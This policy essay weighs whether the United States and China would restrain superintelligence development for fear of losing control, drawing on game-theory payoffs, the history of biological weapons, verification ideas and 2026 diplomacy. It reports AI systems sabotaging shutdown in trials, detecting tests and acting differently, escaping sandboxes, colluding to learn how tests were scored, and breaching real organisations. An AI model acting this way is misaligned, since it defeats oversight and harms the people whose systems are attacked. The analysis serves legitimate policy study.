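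Their historical cases are good evidence that states cheat on treaties when they want the weapons. They are weaker evidence about how states would treat a weapon that might destroy the state that builds it, because Germany did not think its new tanks and aircraft would attack it. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that AI models have begun to resist being shut down, and call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of the most advanced systems. But they never estimate the risk of losing control or explain how it affects their advice to hurry. That advice makes sense given the risks in the first row of the example, but given those in the second row, it makes sense only if China is likely to build anyway.

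Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. That shows one company's ambitions, but not that the Chinese government seeks a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues find no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and blame American officials and technology companies for much of the talk of a race. Public statements would not reveal a secret programme, so the evidence can't settle the matter. But in a stag hunt, one side can start a race because it wrongly believes the other is already racing.

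### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest historical example of a major power giving up a weapon partly because it feared losing control of it. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, limited American research to defence and ordered plans for disposing of the existing weapons. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

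His government had other reasons too. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it didn't need germ weapons to deter a major attack. Germ weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes it hard for commanders to plan their use. They were also cheap enough for much poorer countries to develop, so the United States stood to gain if other governments came to see them as unacceptable.

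The weapons had some military value, however. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, and the military chiefs wanted to keep the option to use them. Most of the diseases in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularaemia, don't spread easily from one person to another. The danger of a global epidemic was therefore a stronger objection to weapons that other countries might build than to most of those the United States already had. Fear of losing control helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, but he also had another weapon that could do the same job.

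Soviet leaders reached a different conclusion. After signing the 1972 ban, the Soviet Union expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. Leading Soviet biologists had argued that genetic engineering would make germs more effective weapons and that the country was falling behind. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had ended their own programme.

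Soviet planners also thought they could manage the danger. By Alibek's account, they meant to use contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague against distant targets, including American cities. Distance and vaccines gave the Soviet Union some protection if an epidemic spread. Nixon had described the risk of epidemics as a reason to give up the weapons, but these planners saw contagion as part of what made them useful.

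In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat and continued its biological weapons programme. A first serious AI accident may likewise fail to persuade every government, because the officials who learn most about it may have the strongest reasons to hide it.

The two governments therefore seem to have had different payoffs from the same weapon. The United States was willing to stop before it had any promise from the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapon and thought the United States still had it. Inspections might have corrected the Soviet mistake or exposed the Soviet programme.

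Superintelligence could be harder to give up than biological weapons, because a government that expects it to be decisive will see no substitute for it. But the fear of losing control could be much stronger. A biological weapon might cause an epidemic in the country that used it, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone there. A government that believed this would have a better reason to abstain than Nixon had when he renounced biological weapons.

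### Judging control before the system exists

Nixon's advisers could study the germs used in biological weapons, and they knew from past epidemics how diseases spread. Governments would have to decide whether to ban superintelligence before there was one to study. One condition in China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons is that nobody can stop them once they have started. An engineer can test for this in a drone by checking whether it has a working recall signal, but cannot check whether a future model would obey one.

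Testing today's models helps only to a limited extent. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that take over AI research themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take one year. Nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of this process without risking the disaster the tests were meant to prevent.

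Test results can also mislead. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward a model for what it does but mostly don't know why it does it, and that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. The most advanced models can often detect tests, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Experts disagree about whether people would notice a dangerous system in time.

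States would therefore have to give up a system that might be uncontrollable but would be extremely valuable if they could control it. If the risk of losing control were 20 per cent, four out of five such systems would work as intended, and any government could tell itself that its own engineers would build one of those four. Such a system would be much harder to give up than a weapon that generals already know is useless.

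One reply is to ban the system only until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A state that accepts such a ban postpones the technology rather than giving it up, and builders have to show that their system is safe before they go ahead.

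But a fairly good test could restart the race. Suppose that, in the second row of the example, a test catches three-quarters of uncontrollable systems and passes every controllable one. The chance that a system that passes is uncontrollable falls to about 6 per cent if one side builds and 8 per cent if both do. These figures are close to those in the first row, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The race would be less dangerous than before, but the two states could no longer both be content to abstain. If the dangerous systems had passed only because they recognised the test, the risk would be as high as ever and the governments would not know it. The states would also have to agree on who runs the test, since each would have a reason to pass its own system and fail its rival's.

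Governments could instead limit the scale of AI projects. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy would yet depend on it. If they are right, such a project would lie outside the "dead zone" where arms control usually fails. They admit that the limit would be harder to check if developers spread the work over many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Size is only a rough guide to danger, so a limit would stop some harmless systems and might miss a small dangerous one.

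A limit on autonomy would target loss of control more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish research in which AI helps people from research that AI does entirely by itself, and a treaty could forbid the second kind. However, a company could hand over a little more work to AI each month, and an outsider would struggle to tell when it had broken the rule. The limit would also take away much of what governments want. Katzke and Futerman consider the ability to act without people a key part of superintelligence's military potential.

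States would probably find it easiest to ban features that seem to help nobody, such as resistance to shutdown. Unlike superintelligence, such resistance can be studied in current models. Dodge and Hochberg describe experiments on OpenAI's o3 model by Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 trials when it had no explicit instruction to allow a shutdown, and still sabotaged it in 7 when told to allow one. The situations were artificial, but a regulator could repeat such trials and keep any model that failed them off the market.

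This resistance to shutdown can develop during training without any engineer intending it, so a government could sign the ban in good faith and break it by accident. A model that accepted shutdown in every test might still resist it later if it had become more capable or could detect that it was no longer being tested.

Armed forces might also see some use in a system that resists shutdown. They would want their own officers to be able to switch it off, but not an enemy who had broken into their network. The system would have to detect and reject forged orders, and an inspector would have to work out whether a system that ignored a shutdown order was defective or working as designed.

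## Do governments now hold back for fear of losing control of AI?

A government that feared losing control of AI would give something up to avoid it. It might cancel a programme, as Nixon did with biological weapons, accept a limit while it was ahead of its rivals, or fund ways to check that they had stopped too. Speeches and voluntary promises are weaker evidence of this fear, because a government can make them and carry on as before. Restrictions can also have other motives. A state may keep a model from the public because criminals could misuse it, or refuse to sell chips because a rival would benefit, without worrying about losing control of AI.

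By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly cancelled an AI programme for fear of losing control of the technology, or accepted a binding limit on how capable its models could become. Either might have stopped something in secret, but that would not reassure its rival. But the two leaders had begun to talk about the danger after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. Britain pays its AI Security Institute to test advanced models, which shows some official concern, although those tests can't reveal whether other states are holding back.

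### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A week later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, and that the attack came while it was testing their hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

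Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AI agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal without authorisation. In September the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

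The Hugging Face attack was only partly a loss of control in the sense used here. OpenAI had not intended the attack and took days to trace it, but was then able to act to contain the agents. The developer of a more capable system might not be able to do so.

The American government responded mainly with inquiries and a voluntary agreement. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Trump at first rejected new rules and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

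The accord probably required little of some signatories. Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The accord also did not limit what the government could build or use.

Washington had imposed a much tougher restriction in June, before the attack, when it issued the export-control instructions that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. But the government apparently feared that people would misuse the models, not that it would lose control of them. Dodge and Hochberg object that users can get round the safeguards on any advanced language model fairly easily, so none could have met the government's standard.

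### What the companies stopped

AI companies gave up more than governments did:

- OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
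- In September an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.
- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

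The last case is the clearest example from 2026 of anyone giving up something valuable because an AI system might not stay under control. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but the test results gave it a direct reason to stop.

None of this was restraint by a state. A company that pauses voluntarily can start again when it likes, and its competitors don't have to stop. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic had already changed its policy in February to allow for this problem. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules,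 which would bind its rivals too. The companies seem readier to hold back if others must do the same, as in a stag hunt.

A government could solve that problem at home by ordering every company to pause at the same time. A two-week pause by all American developers would have used up about 4 per cent of a one-year lead over China. In September Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, so by his own estimate the United States could have paused and kept nearly all of it.

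### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing it (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The alerts would cover incidents that threatened national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

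When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

If a runaway American AI agent broke into Chinese banks, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick alert from American officials through the channel could prevent an unwanted war, provided China believed it. But the channel would deal only with the consequences of losing control. Neither country would have to build its AI more slowly, and each would give up only some secrecy about its accidents.

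Even that small sacrifice is uncertain. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that in mid-November the channel was still not working and senior officials were relying on direct contact with one another.

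Bessent had more ambitious plans for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a first step towards verification, because two governments that measured danger the same way could interpret each other's results. Each would still need a way to confirm that the other had tested its most powerful model and reported the results honestly.

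Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Besides their unwritten understanding on military decisions, they discussed the risks of AI in general. Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account describes no agreed mechanism for this. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

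The next day in Washington, he promised "joint guardrails" and gave a reason close to a fear of losing control. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports.

This was a real change from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have become more worried about the technology, but he also had political reasons to sound more cautious. His party had just lost the midterm elections badly, and voters from both parties had shown they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. A series of technology failures had also led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Neither government has said what the guardrails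 are, so Trump has not yet had to give anything up.

### Trying to win

At the same press conference, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". In September, just after agreeing to the alert channel, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He added that other countries wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. These remarks deserve the same scepticism as his remarks about safety, because leaders often boast about winning. His government's actions are better evidence, and most of them point towards competition.

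On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting round earlier limits by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain an American licence, or they may face further restrictions. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence to buy advanced chips, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

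The rule limits what China can build but not what the United States can build. Someone who feared losing control of AI might still support it because, as Aschenbrenner argues, a country with a long lead has time to slow down at the critical moment. But Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, did not describe the lead as a chance to slow down. After Shenzhen he said, "We must stay ahead," and called American frontier laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

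Earlier in the year, the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists. Disagreement among officials explains why the government relaxed its controls and then tightened them better than a steady fear of uncontrollable AI does. The Commerce Department had resisted the new rule while Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, pushed for it, according to CNN's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.

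Trump also wants more computing power in the United States. According to WGCU, he said he would keep promoting data centre construction there and would penalise companies that built data centres abroad.

The Pentagon has been the most explicit about the choice between speed and control. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment (AI systems not behaving quite as their operators want). The strategy came before the summer's incidents, so it can't show how the armed forces reacted to them. But Hegseth announced his plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

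### Would limits on AI help China catch up?

China says more than the United States about the need for international rules, but Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026, think it does so to gain an advantage rather than out of greater fear. They call international frameworks for governing AI an "attack vector". In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they expect would let Beijing shape the rules, obtain other countries' technology and delay the leading country while China caught up. They point out that less than four months after the proposal, it came to light that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's tools in a hacking campaign.

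Dodge and Hochberg cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and they conclude that cooperation on a technology with military uses tends to spread it. This is a good warning against sharing advanced models with a rival, but it is less relevant to an agreement to stop building them, because neither side would have to hand over its technology.

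They also think verification is nearly impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or fraudulent emails, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They want the United States and its allies to withhold what China needs to build advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs could last another five to ten years.

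This alternative needs monitoring too. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings wouldn't work for computing power, yet they want the United States to control chips already abroad and stop Chinese customers from renting them. They admit that current enforcement is poor. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review of public documents found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States could trace chips well enough to keep them from China, its records could also help to check a limit on very large AI projects. But those records wouldn't show how China used chips it had made itself, so a mutual limit would still require access to Chinese data centres.

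A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that "no country can remain immune" to harm from AI, and suggests that preventing this harm may matter more than the rivalry between China and the United States. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a reason of their own to obey a ban on uncontrollable AI. They could still be tempted to cheat if they thought their own engineers could keep such a system under control.

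China could be sincerely worried and also hope to catch up. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a controlled victory was worth +10, a rival's controlled victory −10, and loss of control −90 to both. Suppose now that the United States is ahead and would win 80 per cent of the races that end safely, and that both governments put the risk of losing control at 5 per cent if both build. For the United States the race is then worth

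0.95 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 0.05 × 90 = 1.2

For China it is worth −10.2. If neither builds, each gets 0. China would therefore want a ban and the United States would not, even though they agree completely about the danger. The United States would prefer a ban only if it thought the risk was above about 6 per cent.

Xi's appeals are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is, because a country that is behind would favour a limit even if it thought the risk was small. If the United States accepted the same limit while it was ahead, that would be much stronger evidence of fear. China could make its appeals more convincing by opening its own data centres to inspectors or by slowing its own developers first, but Dodge and Hochberg's theory predicts that it will do neither.

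### Congress and the Miami summit

Some American politicians want to go much further than Trump. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA. She said this could not wait until 2027.

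One member's appeal is far from being a law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to The Straits Times' *Fresh off China trip, Trump bobs and weaves in freewheeling press conference*, but they would need two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more modest bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability when the armed forces use AI, and neither has become law. Wang's essay also shows that people can fear superintelligence and keep working for companies developing advanced AI.

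The next chance for an international agreement was the summit of the G20 group of large economies, hosted by the United States in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September a White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 can't force its members to do anything, but national regulators can cite the wording it agrees on.

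The United States had also cut the G20's 16 working groups to four and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and new technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). This made a G20-wide agreement to restrain AI unlikely. The United States and China could still make one between themselves, and a government can oppose a global regulator while wanting a narrower deal with its only serious rival.

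American planners had seen Miami as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting since at least July (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Two weeks beforehand, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In other remarks, he said only that China would send someone (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026).

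If the two leaders did meet, they could begin by deciding which AI incidents each country must report. Agreeing to report that an AI system had escaped its developer's control would be a small but real sacrifice, because the admission would be embarrassing and might reveal a weakness to the other side.
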